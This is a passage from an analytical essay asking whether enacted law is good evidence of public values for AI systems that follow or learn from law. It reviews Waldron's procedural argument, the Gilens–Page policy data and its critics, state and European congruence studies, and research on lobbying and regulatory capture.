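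Scholars who support the project have raised related questions. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report discussions among more than forty participants in Cambridge. They ask whether a law-following system should follow a statute's wording or its aims, and what it should do when a rule favours companies over consumers. They also warn that automatic compliance could apply rarely enforced rules more aggressively than legislators ever intended. A system designed to avoid judgements about values would still need answers to these questions.

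### Authority from a fair procedure

*Law and disagreement* (Waldron, 1999) presents legislation by a representative assembly as especially suitable for a society whose members disagree about fundamental principles. On this account, people have reason to respect a law they think mistaken because it settles a disagreement in a way that treats the people on each side as equals. The law doesn't need to reflect a consensus, which may not exist.

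Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, develops the argument through an imaginary citizen who has lost a vote on a question of rights. She asks why these legislators should decide the matter, and why by majority vote. Waldron answers that the citizen had the same part in electing them as everyone else, and that majority voting gives her "the greatest say possible compatible with an equal say for each of the others". Millions of people could make the same complaint, and giving her view more weight would mean giving someone else's less.

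Waldron supports this with a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952. For a choice between two options, majority rule is the only decision rule that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and breaks a tie when one voter switches sides, in favour of the side that voter joins. A rule requiring a two-thirds majority for change does not treat both options alike, because it favours the existing law.

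Waldron's argument is about whether courts should be able to overrule legislatures. He thinks an outvoted citizen has a stronger complaint when nine judges decide than when a legislature does. Judges also settle their disagreements by majority vote, but they represent nobody, so the argument from equal citizenship doesn't apply to them. The objection extends easily to AI developers, who have even less of a democratic mandate. A company that trained its systems to disregard statutes it disliked would be overruling the legislature, though nobody appointed it.

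A procedure can have this kind of authority without being evidence of what people value. If a town splits evenly over two bus routes and agrees to toss a coin, the result is fair and the losers should accept it, but it is no evidence of which route people prefer. Conversely, a colonial governor might poll the inhabitants carefully and always enact what most of them want. The decrees would be excellent evidence of majority opinion, but the inhabitants would have no say in making them. Waldron explicitly does not assume that laws from a well-run legislature are good or just.

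In *Democracy and Disagreement*, Eisgruber (2002) rejects Waldron's suggestion that disagreement by itself obliges a democratic government to be neutral and that majority voting is neutral in the right way. People also disagree about what counts as an equal say, so a fair procedure for settling moral disputes depends on an answer to one of them. Estlund, in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, calls Waldron's faith in democratic legislation "unusual and inspiring". Waldron does accept a limit on voting. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin persuaded him that people in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on who goes overboard. They could still vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws.

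### What capture and exclusion do to the claim of fairness

Defending law by its authority avoids the objection that law records people's values inaccurately, but not the objection that some people have too much influence over it. If a lobby decides what a statute contains, the outvoted citizen did not have an equal say, and Waldron's answer to her fails. Waldron allows for this by assuming a legislature in reasonably good working order, elected by all adults. His conclusion, quoted by Hutchinson (2009) in *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review*, covers only reasonably democratic societies whose main problem is disagreement, not dysfunctional legislatures.

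*Authority, Equality and Democracy* argues that legitimate political authority requires an equal distribution of political power, and that different principles of equality should govern deliberation and the final decision. This distinction helps in judging lobbying. Every citizen may have one vote while sugar producers draft the tariff bill and meet the committee chair each week. That procedure is fair if fairness requires only equal votes, but probably unfair if it also requires a roughly equal chance to influence the discussion beforehand.

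Capture still damages the two defences differently. In the earlier example of 101 legislators, if ten always vote for a lobby, the likelihood ratio of the lobby's law falls from about 5 to 1.8. That is a large loss of evidence, but a citizen might still call a legislature with 91 independent members reasonably fair. Waldron's standard is "reasonable fairness, not perfect fairness", and it applies to the legislature as a whole. A citizen can therefore have reason to obey a tariff that a lobby obtained, because the same legislature decides other matters fairly. But the fairness of those other decisions is not evidence that the public supports the tariff.

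Waldron also treats legitimacy as partly comparative, so a flawed legislature may still be more legitimate than the alternatives. For AI, the alternative is often a policy that a developer wrote. Law compares less well with such a policy if AI companies have shaped the statutes their systems must follow. Kolt and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, in which AI systems help write the laws that govern them, and compare it to regulatory capture.

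Denying people the vote damages a law's authority more than its accuracy as evidence of what the majority wants. A segregation law may match the majority's wishes, but under Waldron's argument, those who could not vote have no reason to accept it. An old statute, by contrast, may be poor evidence of current opinion and still keep its authority, provided that today's citizens can repeal it on equal terms. If repeal needs a supermajority, supporters of the old law have more than an equal say, which weakens its authority too.

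### The questions on which the views part

The favourable view and the two that deny law special standing depend on different answers to several factual questions:

- How much does law change when public opinion changes? Nay's view needs a strong connection. Critics who treat law as one source among many can accept a weak one and give law less weight. Waldron's argument needs citizens to have roughly equal influence, and some laws will differ from public opinion even then.
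- How much of the law do organised interests control, and can an observer tell which parts? If the influence is large but easy to locate, law could remain good evidence elsewhere.
- Are other records of values biased in different directions from law? If they share its biases, combining them with law achieves little.
- Do statutes have purposes that a reader can recover in cases the legislators did not foresee? If not, both learning values from law and following its spirit require the reader to supply values.

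The remaining disagreements are moral, and better measurement would not settle them:

- Does passage by a democratic legislature make a law legitimate? Nay has said that the case for law depends on this. Some critics deny that a government can make a law legitimate just by imposing it.
- How unequal can political influence become before people no longer owe a legislature's decisions respect?
- Whose values should count? Foreigners and future generations have no vote, but a country's laws can affect them greatly.
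- If law reflected the majority's wishes perfectly, would an AI system be right to adopt them? A critic who thinks majorities are sometimes badly wrong about civil rights would say no, even if every distortion in lawmaking disappeared.

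## Does enacted law follow what majorities want?

Political scientists test whether law follows opinion by comparing survey answers about proposed laws with what governments did next. Some studies measure congruence and others responsiveness. Most of this work is about the United States, and much of it uses a single dataset that the political scientist Martin Gilens built from two decades of national polls.

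### Gilens and Page's 1,779 proposals

Gilens and Benjamin Page used the dataset in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which some news outlets reported as showing that the United States is an oligarchy. The dataset covers 1,779 proposed changes to national policy that pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002. Gilens's team checked whether the government made each change in full within four years of the poll. It did so for 588 of them, about a third.

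Gilens also compared support among people with different incomes. Because the polls used different income brackets, he used the answers from each bracket to estimate support at fixed points in the income distribution: the 10th percentile (the poor), the 50th (the middle) and the 90th (the affluent). Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, points out that an affluent family by this measure earned just over $155,000 in 2022, and gives the example of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California.

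Support among middle-income people and support among the affluent each predicted what the government did when considered separately. The coefficient, which measures how steeply adoption rises with support, was 0.64 for the middle-income group and 0.81 for the affluent. Gilens and Page then put both groups and the positions of interest groups into one model, so that each coefficient measured how much a group's support mattered when the other positions stayed the same. The affluent coefficient fell only slightly, to 0.76, but the middle-income coefficient fell to 0.03. According to this model, the government adopts about 18% of proposals that one in five affluent people favour and about 45% of those that four in five favour, but the adoption rate barely changes with middle-income support. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy.

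Middle-income people could get what they want very often and still have no independent influence, if they succeed only when the affluent want the same thing.

### Who wins when the middle and the affluent disagree

Affluent and middle-income people usually want the same thing. Across the proposals, the correlation between their levels of support is 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 proposals, or 89.6%. On the other 185, the affluent got the outcome they wanted 98 times (53%) and the middle-income group 87 times (47%). Bashir (2015) had already reported the 47% figure and contrasted it with a newspaper columnist's summary that the elite "almost always wins" such disputes.

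The affluent had an advantage, even though these figures look like equal treatment. Most proposals fail whoever supports them, and the middle wanted no change in 107 of the 185 disputes. If the government had ignored both groups and adopted 32% of the proposals, the middle would have won about 98 disputes instead of 87. The government adopted 37% of the changes that the affluent wanted and the middle opposed, and 26% of those that the middle wanted and the affluent opposed. This gap is much smaller than the one between the coefficients of 0.76 and 0.03.

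The conference version of *When do the Rich Win?* also includes the poor and sorts all 1,779 proposals by which groups had a majority in favour.

| Groups with a majority in favour | Proposals | Adopted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 546 | 130 | 24% |
| Poor only | 70 | 13 | 19% |
| Middle only | 24 | 9 | 38% |
| Affluent only | 91 | 35 | 38% |
| Poor and middle | 54 | 11 | 20% |
| Poor and affluent | 16 | 5 | 31% |
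| Middle and affluent | 97 | 33 | 34% |
| All three | 881 | 352 | 40% |

Some of these rows cover too few proposals to support firm conclusions, especially the 24 that only the middle favoured and the 16 that only the poor and the affluent favoured. In the larger rows, changes that all three groups wanted still failed 60% of the time, and the government adopted nearly a quarter of the changes that all three opposed. When the poor and the middle favoured a change but the affluent did not, it was adopted only about half as often as changes that all three groups favoured.

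Branham and colleagues also looked at which policies each group won. In 22 years of data, the middle never got a conservative policy adopted over the opposition of the affluent. The affluent got 15 conservative and 8 liberal policies adopted over the opposition of the middle. These figures suggest a small but systematic bias, with policy on disputed questions probably ending up somewhat to the right of where the middle wanted it.

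### Winning by coincidence

Enns argued in 2015 that middle-income people are about as well served as the affluent because the two groups rank policies similarly. Even on the 18% of policies where their support differed by more than ten percentage points, the correlation between the two groups' support was 0.68. Middle-income people might support every proposal less than the affluent do and still rank the proposals in much the same order. A government that followed only the preferences of the affluent would then also adopt many of the proposals that middle-income people like most.

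Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that agreeing with a policy is different from influencing it. Ordinary citizens who get their way because richer people agree with them are "coincident beneficiaries", and nothing protects them if the agreement ends. Gilens also pointed to a set of policies on which changes strongly favoured by the affluent were twice as likely to be adopted as changes strongly favoured by middle-income people. Enns answered that this set made up only 5.1% of the data. He estimated that treating the two groups equally would have changed about 20 outcomes in more than two decades.

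Gilens is right that coincidence is a poor substitute for political equality, but law can be evidence of what people want even if their wishes didn't cause it. For this purpose, the coefficient of 0.64, which includes coincidence, is more relevant than the 0.03, which leaves it out. However, we can't rely on coincidence for questions that divide people by income. Someone who saw that many uncontroversial statutes match what middle-income people want would be overconfident if they assumed the same of a statute on the minimum wage.

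### Whether the 0.03 is reliable

Bashir also challenged the 0.03 estimate. He simulated data in which middle-income people had substantial influence, with a coefficient of about 0.4, and ran an analysis like Gilens and Page's on it. More than 20% of the runs gave a coefficient close to zero. If that is right, their method could easily miss real influence.

Gilens reran Bashir's code and traced the result to how Bashir had built the simulation. Converting the simulated outcomes to yes or no had shrunk the coefficients before the analysis. Bashir had then kept only the roughly 5% of simulated datasets that resembled the real one in certain respects, and in these the middle's influence was unusually weak. Without these two steps, fewer than 1% of runs gave a coefficient near zero. Gilens added that a high correlation between two groups' preferences makes estimates less precise but does not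 bias them. This seems a good answer to the simulation, but it doesn't affect Bashir's count of who won the disputes.

Measurement error is another reason for doubt. The wording of a survey question can push rich and middle-income respondents in the same direction, which makes their views look more alike than they are. Gilens and Page tried to correct for this by comparing 116 sets of similar questions, which lowered the correlation between the groups from 0.94 to 0.78. Enns argues that Gilens and Page almost certainly overestimated the shared error, and that the results change with the size of the correction. Since nobody knows the true size of the error, the small standard error understates the uncertainty in the 0.03 estimate.

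### Simpson's paradox

Before working with Page, Gilens had used a simpler method that many later researchers copied. He kept only the proposals on which support among the poor and the affluent differed by more than ten points. Across these 723 proposals, the coefficient was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. Enns (2026) shows that this method can produce the same result even if the government responds equally to both groups.

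The problem is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. Suppose a legislature considers 400 proposals, 100 in each row of this table.

| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 45% |
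| The poor | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Among the proposals that the affluent like more, adoption rises from 35% to 45% as support among the poor rises from 30% to 50%. Among those that the poor like more, it rises from 25% to 35% as their support rises from 50% to 70%. But across all 400 proposals, the adoption rate is 35% whether the poor's support is 30%, 50% (the average of 45% and 25%) or 70%, so the poor appear to have no influence. Adoption still rises steadily with affluent support, from 25% to 35% to 45%.

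Two very different legislatures could have produced this table, and its four rows are not enough to tell which one did. One ignores the poor and adopts proposals at a rate of 10% plus half the percentage of affluent people who support them. The other gives each group equal weight, but proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do start with a ten-point advantage for some other reason, such as weaker opposition from organised groups.

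Enns finds the same structure in the real data. In 1,000 simulated datasets where the poor and the affluent had equal influence, Gilens's method typically gave coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, nearly the same as for the actual proposals. After Enns adjusted for the advantage that proposals have when the affluent like them more than the poor do, the real coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. The original method also implied that Congress ignored women, and in one analysis that it did the opposite of what they wanted, which is hard to believe because women are more than half the electorate.

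Enns does not conclude that the poor have equal influence. When he simulated a government that followed only the preferences of the affluent, the corrected method still gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31, because the two groups' preferences are so similar. The data cannot show which income group the government follows, but they do show that policy responds to the public as a whole, even after Enns accounts for the positions of business and other interest groups.

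The statistician Andrew Gelman questioned how much this changes. In an exchange with Enns published as *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”?* (2026), Gelman noted that proposals are still more likely to become law when the affluent like them more than other people do, which sounds close to the usual reading of Gilens. Enns doubted that this higher chance of passing always helps the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of them and 6% of the poor favoured a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. A higher chance of passing the cut would have gone against what 83% of the affluent wanted. But a higher chance does help them on popular proposals, where Enns concedes it may be an advantage.

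Gelman and Enns agree that the data don't cover the very rich, whose influence is probably much greater. Enns also cites research by Brunner, Ross and Washington that doesn't rely on polls. They compared how California legislators voted on 77 issues with how the state's richest and poorest neighbourhoods had voted on the same issues, and did not find that people with lower incomes were less well represented.

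### What an adopted law says about opinion

Published adoption rates provide real likelihood ratios to replace the invented ones in the heating example. In Gilens and Page's model, the government adopts about 45% of proposals that four-fifths of the affluent favour and 18% of those that one-fifth favour, a ratio of 2.5. An observer who thought these two levels of support equally likely, and then learned that the proposal had become law, should be about 71% confident (2.5/3.5) that four-fifths of the affluent favoured it.

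That figure somewhat overstates how well the law follows majority opinion, because it compares overwhelming support with overwhelming opposition. Observers more often want to know whether a majority is in favour at all. Adding up the rows of the table from Branham and colleagues shows that a majority of the middle favoured 1,056 of the proposals, and the government adopted 405 of them (38%). It adopted 183 of the remaining 723 (25%). The ratio of the two rates is about 1.5, so an observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that a majority favours a proposal should raise that to 60% on learning that it became law.

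| Group | Adopted if a majority is in favour | Adopted if not | Ratio for a law, and confidence | Ratio for no law, and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 39% | 23% | 1.7 (63%) | 0.80 (44%) |
| Middle | 38% | 25% | 1.5 (60%) | 0.83 (45%) |
| Poor | 37% | 27% | 1.4 (58%) | 0.86 (46%) |

On this like-for-like comparison, an adopted law is weak evidence of what any income group wants, and only slightly better evidence for the affluent than for the middle or the poor. An observer would need about seven independent laws, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and all bearing on the same value, to go from 50% to 95% confidence that a group holds that value. Independent laws are hard to find. Bashir notes that at least nine of the survey questions in Gilens's data concern the North American Free Trade Agreement, so a single decision counts as nine victories for the wealthy.

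The ratio also depends on what the observer already knows. It is 1.5 for an observer who knows only that the law was adopted. If Gilens and Page's model is right, an observer who already knows what the affluent and the interest groups want can infer almost nothing more about the middle's preferences from the law's adoption. The adoption rate is about 30% whether or not the middle supports the law, so the ratio is 1.

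The last column of the table shows that the absence of a law is weaker evidence about what people want than its presence. Learning that the government adopted a proposal raises confidence in middle-income support from 50% to 60%, while learning that it did not lowers confidence by only five points, because most proposals fail even when people want them. If the chance of a law is *p* when the majority wants it and a smaller *q* when the majority does not, the law's presence is stronger evidence than its absence whenever *p* + *q* is less than 100%. For middle-income people, the sum is 64%.

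This affects what an observer can infer from old statutes. Repealing a law is a policy change, and most proposed changes fail. If repeals succeed about as often as other changes, an observer who is 50% confident that most people want to keep a law should become about 55% confident after learning that a recent attempt to repeal it failed. If nobody has tried to repeal a law, its survival is even weaker evidence that most people want to keep it.

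Across the dataset, the outcome matched what most middle-income people wanted in 945 cases, or 53%. If the government had adopted the same number of proposals at random, about 47% would have matched. Of the 834 mismatches, 651 were popular changes that the government didn't make. When a situation persists, it therefore makes sense to suspect inertia before concluding that people are content with it.

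All these ratios come from poll questions, which tend to cover prominent issues, so the ratio for an obscure provision of the tax code is probably closer to 1. The dataset also leaves out popular ideas that never became proposals.

### Thirty-nine policies in fifty states

State laws offer a different test, because fifty legislatures decide similar questions for electorates with different views. But few polls are large enough to measure opinion in every state. A national poll of 1,500 people would typically include two or three from Wyoming.

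In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated opinion in each state from national polls, using a method called multilevel regression and poststratification. The first stage models how people's answers vary with characteristics such as age, race and education, and with the state they live in. Where a state has few respondents, the model relies more on data from similar people and similar states. The second stage averages the model's predictions for each type of person, weighted by that type's share of the state's population in the census. Suppose the model predicts that 60% of adults under 45 and 40% of older adults support a policy. If 30% of a state's adults are under 45, the estimate for that state is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40, or 46%. Real applications use many more types of people and adjust for differences between states.

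Lax and Phillips estimated support for 39 policies in areas including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education, then compared it with each state's law. They found that policy was highly responsive to opinion on the specific issue, even after accounting for other influences. Yet state law matched majority opinion only about half the time.

A coin toss would also match the majority half the time. Law can be this responsive without being congruent if states act only when support is well above 50%. If every state adopted a policy once support passed 70%, the states with the law would always be those that wanted it most, but every state with support between 50% and 70% would lack a law that most of its voters wanted. An observer could tell from the laws which states supported the policy more, but couldn't conclude that a majority opposed it in the states without the law.

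Lax and Phillips found that policy responded too strongly to a state's general ideology and to the party in power, so laws were more polarised than the people living under them. Someone who inferred values from the laws of a liberal state and a conservative one would therefore exaggerate how much their residents disagree. Law matched opinion better on prominent issues, which fits McAdams's argument that legislators judge opinion carefully when voters are watching. Estimation error explains part of the 50% figure, since a state with 51% support can easily appear to have 49%. But such close cases can't account for most of the mismatches unless opinion is nearly always evenly split.

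### Evidence from other democracies

The American results might reflect American institutions, which make it unusually hard to pass laws. In *The Opinion-Policy Nexus in Europe and the Role of Political Institutions* (2019), Anne Rasmussen, Stefanie Reher and Dimiter Toshkov studied specific policy issues in 31 European democracies. They found that countries were much more likely to have a policy when more of the public supported it, and that policy matched majority opinion to a substantial degree. They found very little evidence that electoral systems or the division of powers affected the relationship between opinion and policy. Their explanation is that an institution may help representation in one way and harm it in another.

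These findings are not directly comparable with Gilens's. He measured whether governments made a proposed change within four years of a poll, whereas the European study measured whether a policy was in place. A measure of existing policy counts every long-accepted law, such as one against drink-driving, as a match with public opinion, and such laws rarely appear in polls about proposed changes. The European measure is arguably closer to the task of an AI system that reads a whole legal code, but agreement on this measure may more easily reflect people coming to accept whatever the law is.

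*The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell, 2023) compares how well policy matches the wishes of different income groups across countries. Its title also fairly describes the result of the American count of disputes between the affluent and people with middle incomes. Enns lists further studies in which the result depends on the region, the policy or the party in power, and some in which policy was closer to the wishes of people with middle or low incomes. The finding that governments ignore everyone except the affluent therefore looks increasingly like an outlier, although much of this work finds a modest advantage for people with higher incomes.

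### When law changes opinion

Law and public opinion might agree because legislators followed the public or because the public's views changed to match the law. In the second case, the law didn't reflect what people valued when it passed, even if the two agree closely later.

Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) studied reactions to the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling that same-sex couples have a right to marry. A court made this law, not a legislature, but the ruling's known date allowed a clear comparison of views before and after it. In an experiment, people led to think that a favourable ruling was likely became more supportive of same-sex marriage and thought other Americans were more supportive too. Tankard and Paluck then surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the ruling. Afterwards, respondents believed that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their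 own attitudes had not changed.

As McAdams's theory predicts, people took the real ruling as evidence of what others approve of. This suggests that the law can influence survey answers about what most people think, though answers about respondents' own views may be fairly safe, at least over a few months.

The law can also change people's own moral judgements. In *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (2019), the legal scholar Bert Huang asked people to judge a driverless car that sacrifices its passenger to save a larger number of people. Their moral intuitions about the sacrifice shifted when they learned of a law on it. The dilemma was unfamiliar, and the law probably influences people more when they have no settled opinion. If so, agreement between law and opinion is least informative on new questions, where an AI system might most need guidance.

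Even a modest influence of this kind can make law appear to reflect people's values when it does not. Suppose most people support a policy in 50 of 100 states, but legislatures ignore public opinion and pass the law in 25 of the states that want it and 25 of the states that don't. The law matches opinion in 50 states, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Over the next decade, majorities come to support the law in 10 of the 25 states that passed it against their wishes. The law now matches opinion in 60 states. It exists in 35 of the 60 states where most people support it (58%) and in 15 of the 40 where they do not (38%), which gives a ratio of about 1.6. This is roughly the ratio for the middle in Gilens's data, even though the legislatures in this example ignored public opinion.

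Gilens's ratio does not have this flaw, because his polls came before the outcomes. The state and European studies are more vulnerable to it, because they compare opinion with laws that may have been in force for years. The bias can also make a government look less responsive than it is. Christopher Wlezien has shown that public demand for more spending tends to fall once spending rises, as a thermostat switches off the heating when a room is warm. A government that gave people the increase they asked for could then appear to disagree with them.

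How much reverse influence matters depends on the question. Opinions that people formed because of a law are still their opinions, so an observer can reasonably use the ratio of 1.6 to judge what they think today. It would be a mistake to use it to judge what the public wanted when the law passed, or to predict whether people would choose the law if they had grown up without it.

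## How far do organised interests bend the law?

The government adopted about a quarter of the proposals in Gilens's polling data that most middle-income people did not favour. Lobbying by organised groups is a common explanation for such laws. How much it explains depends on which groups manage to organise, what they ask for, and how often they get it.

### Why some groups organise and others do not

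People who share an interest often fail to act on it. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help. Each member therefore does best by letting the others pay for the campaign. In a small group, one member may gain enough from the law to make it worth paying for the campaign alone. In a large group nobody gains that much, so the group stays unorganised unless something forces members to contribute or rewards them separately for doing so.

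A hypothetical import quota on window glass shows the difference. It would raise prices enough to cost each household $3 a year.

| Who | How many | Effect on each per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glassmakers | 5 | gain of $8 million | gain of $40 million |
| Households | 20 million | loss of $3 | loss of $60 million |

If a $1 million lobbying campaign raises the quota's chance of passing from 10% to 60%, it is worth $4 million to each glassmaker in the first year. Any one of them would pay for it even if the other four contributed nothing. Households could outspend them by giving ten cents each, which would raise $2 million. But no single household's ten cents would affect the result, and learning about the quota would take time worth more than the $3 it would cost each household. The quota could easily become law, although it costs households $20 million more than the glassmakers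 gain and most people would vote against it if asked.

The number of beneficiaries matters as well as the size of the prize. If 5,000 workshops shared the same $40 million, the campaign would be worth only $4,000 to each, and none would pay for it alone. Industries with few firms avoid this problem. Olson cites figures showing that 153 of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry had fewer than 20 members.

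Large groups do sometimes organise. After 1914 the US government helped to pay for county agents, who taught farmers better methods, and many states funded an agent only where farmers had formed an association. Members got the agent's help first, so farmers had a private reason to join. The American Farm Bureau Federation, which became the country's largest farm lobby, grew out of these associations.

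Olson argued that a single industry has disproportionate power over questions that matter mainly to itself, because it is often the only organised party. Business as a whole has less of an advantage, since it has the same difficulty organising as any other large group, and on national questions it faces unions and other organised opponents. Olson noted that it had failed to stop the growth of progressive taxation and social welfare legislation. If he is right, narrow provisions such as tariffs and tax exemptions deserve more suspicion than statutes that affect nearly everyone.

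### Regulation as something an industry acquires

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler extended this reasoning to regulation, which many economists had thought protected the public. He argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

Cash subsidies attract new firms that claim a share, so established companies often prefer rules that keep competitors out. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year. Refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that they would have had to share it with every new company that entered the business.

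Politicians grant industries favours because they need votes and money. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries gives all ten a reason to fund an opponent. Other people lose a little from each favour, but few of them will vote on the basis of oil quotas or airport subsidies. In Stigler's account, the political process acts on strong preferences and filters out weak ones, even when a majority holds them. A law that costs each person a few dollars can therefore pass whether or not the public likes it. Its passage is very weak evidence of what the public values, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

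Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so railways had the most reason to want low limits where their average haul was short. Farmers, who owned nearly a million trucks, wanted high limits. The public had reason to accept heavier trucks where the roads were good. Across 48 states, each additional 100 miles in the average railway haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. Limits were also higher where farms had more trucks and where more of the roads had good surfaces. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. The railways' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with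 the trains.

The test supports a milder claim than the one Stigler made. Road quality, a public concern, helped predict the limits alongside the private interests of farmers and railways. The theory did worse in a second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry. Stigler admitted that the results were not robust, and more than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant. An essay in ProMarket, a magazine about economics and politics, lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses of Stigler's article.

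The economist Sam Peltzman kept a less absolute form of Stigler's insight, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Requiring companies to prove new drugs safe may benefit patients on balance, but large companies can bear the cost more easily than small ones. Similarly, the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, and their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. The fact that big companies gained from such a law does not show that the public opposed it.

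### Statutes as bargains

An industry that pays for a law wants it to last, but legislators cannot bind their successors by contract. Landes and Posner (1975), in *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective*, treat statutes as bargains between legislators and interest groups. They argue that these bargains survive later legislatures partly because repealing a law takes as much time and agreement as passing one, and partly because independent judges apply a statute as the legislature that passed it understood it.

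Landes and Posner give the example of a heavy tax on margarine that the dairy industry obtains from Congress. A year later, margarine producers offer Congress generous inducements to remove it. Repeal would be slow, but judges who carried out the current members' wishes could achieve the same result at once by refusing to enforce the tax. Independent judges would keep enforcing it, which makes the original bargain more valuable to the dairy industry. They calculate that, with an interest rate of 10% and a 20% risk in each period that the courts will nullify the law, a benefit lasting ten periods or more is worth nearly three times as much as one lasting a single period.

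Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994), in *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains*, call this theory "seriously deficient" as an explanation of why independent courts exist. Keeping courts independent is itself a collective-action problem, because each legislator would like an exception for a favourite cause and suffers little of the harm when judges lose their independence. This is a strong objection to the theory's account of how independent courts arose, but a weaker one to the narrower point that such courts and slow procedures, whatever their origin, preserve special-interest laws along with the rest.

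### What lobbying changes in legislatures

Gilens and Page's model of 1,779 proposals included the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, among them business associations, unions and membership organisations. When five groups strongly opposed a proposal and none supported it, the predicted chance of adoption was 16%. When the groups were strongly in favour, it was 47%, about 2.9 times as high. The equivalent ratio for strong support and strong opposition among the affluent was slightly lower, at 2.5.

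The groups' positions were almost uncorrelated with what average citizens wanted (0.04 for all groups together, 0.12 for membership organisations and −0.10 for business groups). Across the whole range of policy, the groups helped the majority about as often as they hindered it, so their influence was more like random error than steady opposition to the public. This should reassure someone who estimates a society's general outlook from its entire legal code, but not someone who reads only banking law or farm law, where the same few groups may win year after year.

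Money seems to matter less than these figures suggest. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington. The issues were identified through interviews with lobbyists so that the sample would not consist only of famous disputes. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy at all. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

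One reason is that rich organisations often oppose each other, or join coalitions with poorer ones, so the side with more money does not always have the stronger case or the more powerful allies. Another is that most lobbying defends existing law, which is hard to change. As Baumgartner and colleagues recognise, this makes their result less reassuring than it seems. Groups that won decades ago already have the laws they want, so a study of attempted changes would find that money achieves little even if money had shaped much of the law that nobody managed to change.

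Lobbying can be highly profitable without having much effect on any particular bill. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2016) studied energy bills and energy-industry lobbying in the 2007–2008 Congress and estimated how much spending changed each policy's chance of enactment. The effect was statistically significant but very small, yet companies earned an average return of over 130% because the policies were worth so much to them. For example, if a policy is worth $460 million to a company and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing from 5% to 5.5%, the expected gain is $2.3 million, a return of 130%. But if the policy does pass, there is only about a one-in-eleven chance that the lobbying made the difference.

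This arithmetic suggests that a heavily lobbied law has not necessarily been bought. However, Kang measured whether policies passed, and lobbyists also work on the wording of bills that are going to pass anyway. A definition that exempts one kind of power station could be worth a great deal of money without changing the bill's chance of passing.

Lobbyists sometimes write the whole bill. In 2019 *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity used a computer program to compare nearly a million bills with model legislation drafted by industry and advocacy groups. They found that over eight years, legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from these models, and more than 2,100 had become law. Some bills had misleading titles. The Asbestos Transparency Act, for example, made it harder for people harmed by asbestos to win compensation.

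Copied bills were only about 1% of the total, though the program could not catch bills that legislators had rewritten in their own words. Copying also does not prove that a law is unpopular, since a small legislature with few staff might borrow a good idea. Its main effect is that the copied laws are not independent evidence of what people value. If seven states pass the same model bill, that is stronger evidence than if one does, because each legislature still had to vote. But it is weaker evidence than seven laws written separately, because the same organisation chose the issue, wrote the bill and probably lobbied for it in all seven states.

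### Regulators and the test for capture

Agencies write far more detailed rules than legislatures do, and fewer people watch them. In the United States, an agency usually publishes a proposed rule and invites public comments before issuing a final version. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters had asked for with how the rules changed between the proposed and final versions. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted.

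Interest groups also lobby agencies before the agencies open proposed rules to public comment, when these contacts are less visible. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution and counted the contacts made before the Environmental Protection Agency published its proposals. Industry had on average about 170 times as many of these contacts as public interest groups. After publication, industry sent 81% of the comments and public interest groups 4%. A study that starts from the published proposal, as Yackee and Yackee's did, will therefore miss anything industry obtained beforehand.

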